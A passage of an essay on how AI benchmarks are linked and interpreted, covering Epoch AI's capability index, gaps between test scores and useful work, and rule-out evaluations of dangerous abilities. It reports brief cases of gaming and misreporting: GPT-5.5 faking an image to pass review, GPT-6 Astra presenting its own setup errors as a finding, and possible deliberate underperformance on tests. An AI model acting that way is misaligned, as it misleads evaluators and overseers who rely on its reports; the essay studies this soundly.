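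This example of the linking uses two tests with a slope of 1 and three invented models. Model A took only the old test, B took both, and C took only the new one.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | Not taken |
| Model B | 82% | 38% |
| Model C | Not taken | 82% |

If the old test's difficulty is set at 0, A's capability is 0 and B's is 1.5. B scored 38% on the new test, which puts B half a unit below that test's difficulty, so the new test's difficulty must be 2. C's capability is 1.5 units above that, at 3.5. C is therefore 3.5 units more capable than A, and would probably score about 97% on the old test.

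The calculation depends entirely on B. If contamination had raised B's score on the old test from 82% to 92%, the calculation would place both the new test and C almost a full unit too high. Real data contain many models like B, so one bad score does less damage, but contamination across a whole generation of models wouldn't cancel out.

### Why some tests can't be linked

A test that every model fails is as hard to link as one that every model passes. Suppose the best model is 6 units below a new test's difficulty. It should score about 0.2%, so it will probably get nothing right on a test of 100 questions. It will also get nothing right if it is 60 units below. Zero scores therefore show that the test is much too hard for current models, but not by how much. ARC-AGI-3 was in roughly this position at launch, when every leading model scored below 1%.

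Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, acknowledge that, for this reason, they probably overestimated the difficulty of the hardest tests. Epoch AI now includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10% and 90%, after adjustments for factors such as guessing. Linking an old test to a new one works best when some models get middling scores on both, so the makers of a new benchmark can help by also testing older models on it.

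The slope determines how wide the useful middle range is. WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code, and the original ARC-AGI puzzles have the same estimated difficulty. But a model needs about 35 more points on the index to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that questions of similar difficulty separate models sharply within a narrow range, while questions of mixed difficulty cover a wider range less precisely. A steep test can therefore saturate quickly without unusually fast progress.

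Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. The original paper used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. It used each model's average score on a benchmark because results for individual questions often weren't available. As a result, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence.

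Scores determine only the differences between models, so the scale's zero point and unit size are arbitrary. Epoch AI fixes both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

### What the index can compare

Epoch AI published these scores from data it accessed on 1 September 2026, shortly before GPT-6 Astra came out:

| Model | Released | Index score | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
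| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | Fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | Fixed |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.0 | 153.3 to 156.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 161.1 | 158.7 to 164.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 161.6 | 158.9 to 164.7 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

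The index easily supports the claim that Fable 5 is better than GPT-4 at the kinds of tasks benchmarks test, even though few useful tests suit both models. It can't show which of the last four models is best. Scores also change when Epoch AI adds data, even when the models themselves haven't changed. In an analysis with data up to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by two points, but by September 2026 GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead.

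The results don't seem to depend heavily on which benchmarks Epoch AI picked. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) built a capability measure from a different set of benchmarks, and its scores for 118 model versions had a correlation of 0.95 with Epoch AI's.

A single score still hides differences between models in particular subjects. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Each version keeps the benchmarks' difficulty and slope but re-estimates a model's capability using only its scores in that subject. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is as good at mathematics tests as a typical model with an overall score of 160.

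As of May 2026, Claude models generally scored higher on the software version of the index than on the overall index, and lower on the mathematics version, according to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026). The mathematics gap seemed to be closing and was under a point for Opus 4.6 and 4.7. When leading models are a point or two apart overall, such differences can decide which one scores higher in a given subject.

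Epoch AI scales the subject-specific versions of its main index to rise at the same overall pace as the index itself. Readers can therefore use them to compare models with one another, but not to tell whether AI is improving faster at mathematics than at software.

### Whether progress has sped up

Epoch AI has used the index to look for acceleration three times. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It fitted two straight lines that meet at a break, trying 5,000 dates for the break, and 8 April 2024 fit best. The top score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, or 1.85 times as fast (90% interval 1.3 to 3.1).

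Two lines almost always fit better than one, so Epoch AI used standard criteria that penalise the extra complexity. The two-line fit still scored better in 80% to 90% of resampled datasets. But Ho and colleagues had tried a similar search on simulated data in which progress never sped up, and they found an acceleration 38% of the time on average. They recommend treating a detected acceleration as a reason to investigate.

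The first analysis did not include smooth curves. In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight shapes, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date. It fitted each shape to the data up to a given date, checked its predictions for the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated the test. It ran this test on the index, METR's time horizon, a set of mathematics tests and WeirdML.

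For all of these except WeirdML, two separate lines fit best, one for ordinary models and a steeper one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several accelerating curves fit about as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration. Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't focused on tasks that allow so few attempts and no outside tools, but it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models.

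The September 2026 update put the rates at 14 points a year for record-setting reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning ones. The underlying scores suggest that reasoning may not explain the whole difference. The top score among non-reasoning models rose only 0.3 points between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, then 11 more by the release of GPT-4.5 a year later. The early scores are imprecise, but non-reasoning models also seem to have started improving faster. Epoch AI notes that developers changed several things in those months, including how much computing power models used to answer and how much reinforcement learning they received.

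### The objection to the scale

All three analyses assume that a point on the index always represents the same amount of improvement. Critics call this the y-axis problem. Suppose the best model's score in four successive years is 10, 20, 30 and 40, which looks like steady progress. Squaring the scores keeps the models in the same order but gives 100, 400, 900 and 1,600, which looks like acceleration. To know whether progress sped up, one has to know on which scale a point always represents the same amount of improvement.

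Points on an individual benchmark don't represent equal amounts of ability. If a model solves 60 more of the 300 problems in a mathematics test, it may have become much better at mathematics, or it may have learned one technique that those 60 problems share. A percentage can support a claim that one model is better, but not that it is twice as good or that it improved twice as much.

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the index's scale as linear, so in theory a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Under the index's logistic formula, each extra point multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed amount, but that amount differs between benchmarks. Ten points multiply the odds by about 2.2 on WeirdML and about 8 on ARC-AGI. Multiplying the odds of success by the same amount also needn't mean the same gain in ability.

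Lewis, who raised a similar doubt about METR's graph, accepts that the index ranks models reasonably well. Replacing the logistic function with another S-shaped curve would change some gaps between models but probably not the overall picture. The more serious assumption is that all benchmarks follow the same curve, only shifted or stretched. There is no obvious reason why chess puzzles, science questions and software repairs should share a curve, and the data are too sparse to test the assumption well.

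Lewis also offers an alternative explanation for the 2024 acceleration. People design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day, and around 2024 they introduced many tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are best at. The benchmarks released since then have slopes about 1.5 times as steep on average. The index may therefore have shifted towards the skills that were improving fastest. METR's original suite also combined a set of very short tasks with a set of longer ones, and the trend in horizons bends near the point where the two sets meet. If both accelerations come from the choice of tasks, their agreement is not independent evidence that progress sped up.

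This is plausible, but the evidence is inconclusive. WeirdML is a single test rather than several joined together, so its steady trend fits Lewis's explanation, but it fits Epoch AI's equally well. The mathematics tests keep to one subject and still show acceleration, which counts against a simple change of subject. However, Lewis points out that only one of them dates from before 2024 and that it has a shallower slope than the rest. The other capability measure, in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, doesn't help much either. Its top score grew at nearly the same rate as Epoch AI's, but the comparison starts in March 2024, too late to show a change that spring.

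Defenders of the acceleration have one good reply to the general form of the objection, which is that a smooth change of scale can bend a straight line into a curve but can't put a sudden corner in it. An abrupt change of pace in 2024 would therefore appear as a corner on any smooth rescaling of the index. But Epoch AI compared eight shapes for the trend and found that a few dozen record-setting models are too few to distinguish a corner from a gentle curve.

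### Measuring progress in outside units

Another reply is to tie the scale to something outside the tests. METR's time horizon uses human working time, and two hours is twice as long as one under any statistical convention. Nguyen and Fithian note that this approach is older than AI benchmarks, citing a framework for rating reading ability. They also note that Epoch AI gives up this kind of interpretability to combine many benchmarks.

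The two scales track each other closely. Ho and colleagues found that their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon, while the typical single benchmark explained 62%. When Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to one doubling of the horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, not far from the 3.6 months that METR reported in November.

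The straight line on Epoch AI's graph and the steep exponential on METR's largely describe the same progress. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 5 points higher than Opus 4.5 on Epoch's index, a small part of the 36-point rise from GPT-4 to Fable 5. Between the same two models, METR's time horizon rose from just under 5 hours to about 12. A doubled horizon shouldn't count as doubled ability. If ability were proportional to the horizon, that one update would be a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5, which hardly anyone believes. The time people need may also rise exponentially as tasks get harder for them, in which case an exponential horizon could reflect steady improvement.

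This objection does not undermine claims that are stated only in terms of task length. The software tasks AI can complete half the time have been getting exponentially longer, and that claim is meaningful and well supported. It is less certain whether the growth rate increased in 2024, because the trend joins different METR task sets.

Claims that depend only on how models rank and when they were released also remain valid. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the first Chinese model on Epoch AI's list to score above GPT-5, and it came out eight months after GPT-5. Stretching the scale would not change that lag, although the margin of error on GLM-5.1's score could change the date when a Chinese model first passed GPT-5. A company can use such a lag to estimate how long its lead will last without knowing how large the lead is in units of ability.

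The claim that AI progress roughly doubled in pace in 2024 is weaker. It fairly describes Epoch AI's index, with a wide margin of error, but it is not an established fact about ability. METR's finding that Anthropic recently began improving its models about twice as fast also relies on a composite of benchmarks, so the same objection applies. The public index had not shown a further acceleration by the end of August 2026. Fable 5's record from June still stood, about 2.5 points below the best score expected by then from the trend since 2024.

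## Whether high scores predict useful work

A reliable measure of progress on benchmarks doesn't show how useful AI is at work. A model might fix 60% of the bugs in a test but save nobody any time, because a programmer has to rewrite most of its fixes. To find out how well scores predict usefulness, researchers need to compare each model's score with the judgment of someone who would have to use its output.

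### Fixes that pass the tests and fail review

In March 2026 METR published such a comparison for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's automatic tests check whether a fix works, though they sometimes reject a good one. A project's maintainers, who decide what goes into its code, also care whether a fix is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else working. METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review 296 AI-written fixes for 95 reported issues. They accepted each fix or requested changes, without being told who or what had written it. The fixes came from five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5.

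Maintainers can be inconsistent or fussy, so METR also gave them 47 of the original human fixes, all of which the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that figure, so a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would score 50%.

Even after this correction, the models' average acceptance rate was 24 points lower than their average score on the automatic tests. METR's figures imply that about 58% of attempts passed the tests and that maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or about 33% after the correction. According to METR, maintainers would not merge roughly half of the passing fixes into the project's main code.

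The correction is imprecise because it rests on only 47 fixes. The true acceptance rate for human fixes could be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. Even at 55%, the models' corrected rate would be only about 41%, so the gap is real, though its size is uncertain.

METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human programmers usually revise a fix after a reviewer comments on it. METR thinks better prompting could solve many of the problems. The review was also somewhat artificial. The maintainers didn't have their usual automatic checks, which may have made them more cautious, but METR told them to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

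The maintainers rejected some fixes because they didn't solve the reported problem or broke other code. They rejected others that worked but were verbose or ignored the project's standards. These reasons show progress that the test scores didn't capture. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of fixes that maintainers would accept barely rose, but many attempts that would once have failed the tests now failed only on code quality.

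Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon also fell from about 50 minutes with the automatic tests to about 8 minutes with the maintainers as judges. Both estimates are rough because SWE-bench tasks don't vary much in length. It is also unclear whether the gap between test scores and acceptance rates is growing. Test scores rose faster, but the difference was no longer statistically significant once METR kept only the models that had been the best available when they came out. All five models are more than a year old.

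### Epoch AI's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI has tested newer models on a wider range of work drawn from its own staff's jobs. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model got its own workspace and Google account, about as much context as a new employee would have, and one attempt at each task without human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

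In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the models' results against a rubric listing what they would expect from a colleague's work. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65% each.

Work can meet 65% of a rubric and still be useless as it stands, because the items aren't equally important or equally hard. A report may have the right length, working links and tidy charts while its main finding is wrong. GPT-6 Astra came close to this when it ran a pilot experiment on other models. It set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer, and it then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. That conclusion would have been wrong even if the rest of the experiment had been done properly. Fable 5.1 had many examples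 of Epoch AI's house style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a simple one.

Hong and colleagues add that a manager would have rejected or sent back each of these drafts if a person had submitted it. The drafts could still save time, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes, and the score doesn't measure how long that takes. Correcting the output limit and rerunning the experiment might take an hour, while replacing a weak research idea might mean starting again.

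The score also leaves out work that AI has already taken over. The researchers dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. If they keep removing tasks that models can do, the average could stay at 65% for years while AI does a growing share of the job.

The November edition, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), again found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although OpenAI had promised "Professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. Two Claude models reached the level Epoch AI expects of a contractor when they analysed a data centre, so whether a model meets a professional standard depends partly on which standard is used.

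The 17-point gap is surprising because the two models roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Fable 5.2's score of 174 was a record at the time (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In October, by contrast, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by three points on the index but only tied with it on Epoch AI's tasks. The index therefore seems a poor guide to which of two leading models will do better work for a particular employer.

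A high overall score may not predict useful work, partly because it averages over different strengths. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three in software engineering. Few benchmarks test graphic design or the choice of a research question. Chance may matter too, since a few good or bad attempts can shift the average by several points when there are only about a dozen tasks.

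Another benchmark based on work ranks the models differently. GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. When *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduced the benchmark, the best model scored 12%. Later that month, GPT-6.2 Astra took first place, ahead of models including Fable 5.2, despite being weak at software engineering, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). Making the tasks realistic therefore doesn't settle which model is best, because a model can be better at some jobs than at others.

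### Freelance projects and their clients

The Remote Labor Index uses work that someone has already paid for. Its 240 projects come from freelancers in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Each includes the client's brief and files, and the work a professional delivered. In one, the client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently shaped stone, and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold.

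Human evaluators stand in for the original clients and compare the AI's version of each project with the professional's. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they consider the AI's version at least as good. This standard may be stricter than a real client's, since a client might accept slightly worse work at a tenth of the price.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 6 of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In mid-2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, or about 99 projects. The margin of error on that last figure is about six points either way, far too small to explain the rise.

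Some of the early rise in scores, from the previous published record of 4.2% to 15.8%, may reflect better elicitation through the harness. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for changes, which improved the results. A business can use a reviewing agent too, so including one doesn't make the higher figure misleading about what AI can do for a client.

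This design partly addresses the validity objection because every task is a complete piece of real work, which is rare among benchmarks. Training models on imitations of the tasks is also less of a problem than it is for a puzzle test, because working on similar commissions is practice for the job itself.

The index can still be gamed, especially if evaluators don't check the work carefully. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it delivered was crude and misshapen, which an evaluator would notice only by opening it in the right software. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to do this and calibrated it on older models, for which human evaluators had found an automation rate of 3.3%. The judge then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human evaluators, and Claude Opus 4.8 a rate of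 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It ranked the models well but greatly overstated how much work they could do, so human evaluators are still needed to measure whether AI can replace a freelancer.

The Remote Labor Index will probably saturate too, perhaps soon, since the score rose from 6 projects to 99 in about a year. It may level off well below 100%, because judges disagree about quality. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human fixes that their own projects had once accepted, and similarly inconsistent evaluators would sometimes prefer a professional's work to equally good AI work. Saturation would still support the claim that AI can do most one-off digital commissions with a clear brief, which is much closer to what employers want to know than a high score on exam questions.

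It would not support the same claim about longer jobs or jobs that involve more contact between people. Nor can we use the index to predict which commissions AI will manage next from how long they take people. On METR's software tasks, AI succeeds less often as the time a person needs increases, but this isn't true on the Remote Labor Index. Models finish in minutes some digital art and coding projects that would take a person hours, but they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

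### Easy questions, answered correctly every time

An employer also needs to know how often a model will fail at something simple. If a model fails once in 30 tries and nobody can predict when, someone has to check all 30. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Google, measures this with 544 questions meant to be easy for people. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a picture of a neon sign.

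The questions come in 136 groups of four, each with an original and three close variants. An original was included only if at least one of five AI models failed it at least once in four tries and at least three of four people solved it. Each model under test answered every question six times. The ordinary score is the share of correct answers. The consistency score is the chance that a model would get all 16 answers right if it answered each of the four questions in a group four times.

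Suppose a model attempts each of the four questions in a group six times. It answers three of them correctly every time and the fourth correctly five times. Its ordinary score for the group is 23/24, or 96%. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six attempts at the fourth question, and only 5 of them leave out the wrong answer. The consistency score is therefore 5/15, or 33%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 86% for consistency. Small differences in the ordinary score became large ones, as they did for the two models that Epoch AI had compared on its own work:

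| Measure | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 174 | About the same |
| Epoch AI's work tasks, share of rubric met | 82% | 65% |
| Humanity's First Exam, single attempts | 93.4% | 97.8% |
| Humanity's First Exam, consistency | 73.7% | 92.4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra was much more consistent than the other model on easy questions but much worse at Epoch AI's work. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but the comparison shows that a model can be reliable on short questions without being good at a whole job.

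Kelly and colleagues chose the questions because models had got them or their variants wrong, so the 86% figure isn't the rate at which models handle simple requests in general. About 73% of the wrong answers were visual mistakes, such as miscounting objects or misjudging which way an arrow points, so a company that uses a model only for text has less to worry about. Extra reasoning also helped much more with text and symbols than with pictures.

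The exam also does not show that people are more reliable. People who tried the original questions answered 90.8% correctly, less than the best models scored on single attempts. If a person had that chance on every question and the mistakes were independent, they would get all four questions in a group right only 68% of the time. People and models mostly make different mistakes. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in images, which people found easy. A manager who is used to checking human work may therefore overlook a model's mistakes.

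### What happened to programmers' output

The studies so far evaluate what a model produces by itself. In 2025, METR ran a randomised trial of people working with AI. Sixteen experienced open-source developers supplied 246 tasks from projects they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or prohibit AI use. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers still believed afterwards that it had saved them about 20% of their time.

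The slowdown surprised METR partly because the best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified by themselves. The later finding about maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising, since these developers had to bring their code up to the standards of their own projects.

The result is now out of date. In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Developers from the first trial finished about 18% faster with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% faster, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR didn't trust the new figures much, because some developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so the trial likely underestimated its benefit.

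Larger studies look at what programmers produce rather than how long they take. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the firm didn't later undo a larger share of them. This result is more encouraging about quality than the maintainers' study, although developers may leave clumsy code in place.

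Writing more code doesn't necessarily produce a proportionate increase in software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Downloads didn't rise to match. A benchmark that accurately measured how well AI writes code would have predicted the increase in coding activity, but not the smaller increase in releases or what happened to downloads.

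### What a better benchmark could fix

Part of the gap between scores and usefulness comes from grading. METR's study isolates this cause better than any other study because it compares test results with maintainers' judgments of the same fixes. Benchmark makers can deal with the problem by having people judge the work as clients or colleagues would, as the Remote Labor Index does. The obstacle is mostly the cost of human judging, at least until AI judges become much better.

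Models in these tests also rarely get a chance to revise. A benchmark could easily send a reviewer's comments back to the model, allow another attempt or two, and record how much of the reviewer's time each accepted fix took. That time matters more than the acceptance rate alone. Suppose a fix takes a maintainer 60 minutes to write, and the maintainer accepts half of the AI's fixes and rewrites the rest from scratch. If a review takes 10 minutes, the maintainer spends an average of 10 + 30 = 40 minutes per fix, a third less than without the AI. If a review takes 30 minutes, the average is 60 minutes and the AI saves no time, although its acceptance rate is the same.

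Missing context is harder to supply, because a benchmark can include a style guide and old reports but not everything someone learns in five years on a project. But missing context probably explains less of the gap between scores and useful work than people assume. Epoch AI gave its models what a new employee would get, and GPT-6 Astra still mistook a result of its own faulty settings for a discovery, an error it could have avoided without knowing anything about Epoch AI.

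After AI has written code, people still have to review it, decide what to release and find users for it. These delays are the most likely reason releases rose so much less than coding activity, though some of the extra code may also have had little value. Benchmarks cannot measure these effects, so researchers have to study them in real organisations. The best method is a randomised trial, but such trials are becoming harder to run because fewer programmers agree to work without AI.

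## Whether harder tests can show that a model lacks a dangerous ability

A developer deciding whether to release a model may need evidence that it can't do something dangerous, such as help an untrained person make a biological weapon. Nobody can safely test that directly, so developers give the model easier tasks that the harm would require. If the model fails those tasks, developers infer that it can't cause the harm either.

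Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report released with the model in February, uses the term "rule-out evaluation" for a test meant to show that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A model that scores below a set level lacks the ability, but a model that scores higher may or may not have it. Anthropic also has more demanding rule-in evaluations, which look for positive signs of danger, but its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision based on all the evidence.

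### What saturation does to the inference

How strongly a failed test suggests that a model is harmless depends on the test. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 out of 1,000 models could give serious help with an attack and 800 could not. On a good test, 95% of the dangerous models pass and only 10% of the harmless ones do. The failures are then 10 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones, so a model that fails is very unlikely to be dangerous.

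As models improve, most of the harmless ones also start to pass the test, because it leaves out the hardest parts of the real attack. If 90% of harmless models pass, a pass is almost no evidence that a model is dangerous.

| Test and result | Dangerous models with this result | Harmless models with this result | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good test, failed | 10 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 1.4% |
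| Saturated test, passed | 190 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 21% |
| Good test with weak elicitation, failed | 100 of 200 | 720 of 800 | 12% |

Of all the models, 20% are dangerous. Among those that pass the saturated test, 21% are, so the developer of a model that passes loses its reassurance but doesn't learn that the model is dangerous.

A harder test can restore the reassurance, but only if a dangerous model would pass it. In the last row of the table, poor prompts or tools make half the dangerous models fail, so a failure is much less reassuring. A model might also underperform deliberately. And if the test requires more skill than the attack does, a model could fail the test and still help with the attack.

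### Anthropic's tests of automated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds is the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Once a model crosses it, Anthropic must explain in writing how it has dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. Claude Opus 4.6 passed most of the automated tests that Anthropic had used to rule out this ability.

In one test, the model has to make a piece of code run faster. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speed-up would take an expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached at most a 190-fold speed-up with the standard harness but 427-fold with an experimental one, so it would have fallen short of the 40-hour mark if it had been tested only with the standard harness.

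With the tests saturated, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of improvements to its harness and tools. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given positive answers. Some had been thinking of an easier or different standard, and the others became more pessimistic on reflection, leaving no positive answers among the 16.

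This is weak evidence for such an important conclusion. The system card describes no similar check of the 11 negative answers, though some of those people may have misunderstood the question too. Anthropic hadn't decided in advance how many positive answers would count as crossing the threshold, and everyone surveyed worked for the company that wanted to release the model. On the other hand, few outsiders know what the job involves as well as the staff do. The staff also complained of specific problems, such as the model struggling to revise its plans when it learned something new.

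Anthropic had better evidence in its records of how staff used the model. Opus 4.6 failed at a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. The threshold requires full automation, so repeated failures at ordinary parts of the job are direct evidence that the model had not reached it, unless a better harness would have fixed them.

Anthropic had also promised to write a sabotage risk report for every leading model more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold, so less depended on whether it did. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz agreed with releasing the model but thought the system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other developer's system was worse.

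In cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 solved nearly all the challenges in the Cybench benchmark when given 30 attempts at each. Anthropic wrote that its existing benchmarks could no longer track progress in this area. Its policy set no formal danger threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic had not claimed that the model fell below one and had no such claim to withdraw. It did strengthen its detection of misuse and begin work on harder tests.

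In assessing Claude Opus 5, released in July, Anthropic relied on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. It treated Opus 5 as able to help make known chemical or biological weapons but not new ones, and judged that it posed no more risk of this sort than Mythos 5. For such a comparison, tests only have to show that the new model is no more capable than the old one. But if Anthropic had underestimated Mythos 5, it would repeat the mistake with Opus 5.

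### OpenAI's two cybersecurity decisions

OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into levels called High and Critical. A model reaches High in cybersecurity if it removes an existing obstacle to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, each for a skill that OpenAI had found in past attacks that did severe damage:

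| Test | Skill | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Finding and exploiting flaws | Planning and running a realistic campaign |
| CVE-Bench, flaws in web applications | Doing so consistently | Flaws in operating systems and other software |
| Cyber Range, a simulated network | Carrying out a whole attack | Active defenders and the clutter of a real network |

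Because of these gaps, OpenAI considers passing all three "necessary but not sufficient" for High. Every earlier model had failed at least one, but GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three in February 2026, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but applied the High safeguards anyway, including automated monitoring and restricted access to the most advanced functions.

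The model scored about the same as its predecessor on the hacking puzzles, and 90% against 87% on CVE-Bench, so it hadn't suddenly become much more dangerous. OpenAI ran 34 CVE-Bench challenges three times each, so the CVE-Bench difference is about three attempts out of 102. But it is easy to confuse failing to rule out a danger with finding one. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the first model that "hits 'high'" for cybersecurity, which sounds as if OpenAI had found a dangerous ability.

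Six months later OpenAI faced the same problem at the next level up, Critical. A model is Critical if it can, for instance, find unknown flaws in many well-defended, important systems and build working attacks on them without human help. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company couldn't rule out this level of ability in Astra, the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Before it knew whether Astra was Critical, OpenAI paused internal work on the model wherever that work didn't yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent.

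On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra had reached the level. The model had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected contamination. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one task in which the model couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it exploited a different one it recalled in the same software.

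OpenAI therefore built a new version from 20 serious flaws made public between June and August. Astra scored 39% on it, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 5.5%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement. During the test, Astra also discovered two unreported flaws and used them in an attack. OpenAI's experts then tested Astra on a well-defended browser and operating system. It found unknown flaws in both, escaped the browser's protections and took full control of the operating system from an ordinary user account. The security company Irregular ran further tests.

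The evidence for Critical is much stronger than the evidence for High was, because Astra performed the dangerous task itself. Nobody had reported the flaws before, so it can't have memorised them. OpenAI's experts still had to judge whether success against a browser and an operating system met a definition that refers to "many" systems. But judging how far a demonstrated ability extends is easier than inferring an ability from puzzles.

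### Biology on paper

OpenAI can test whether a model can attack a browser by letting it try on an isolated computer. Biology tests rely on substitutes, because nobody can responsibly let a model help make a dangerous pathogen. The simplest substitutes are sets of questions. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a post published by METR (2026).

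Knowing facts doesn't make someone competent in a laboratory, so developers also test troubleshooting. OpenAI thinks one of the main obstacles for a novice is tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up from colleagues or from their own failures. For a test called TroubleshootingBench, scientists wrote down procedures they had used, introduced realistic mistakes and described the failed results. The model has to work out what went wrong. The procedures aren't online, which makes contamination less likely.

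A model reaches OpenAI's High level in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known severe threat. GPT-6 Astra had these results on the four tests OpenAI uses for that level.

| Test | Questions | OpenAI's threshold | Score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, some with images | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
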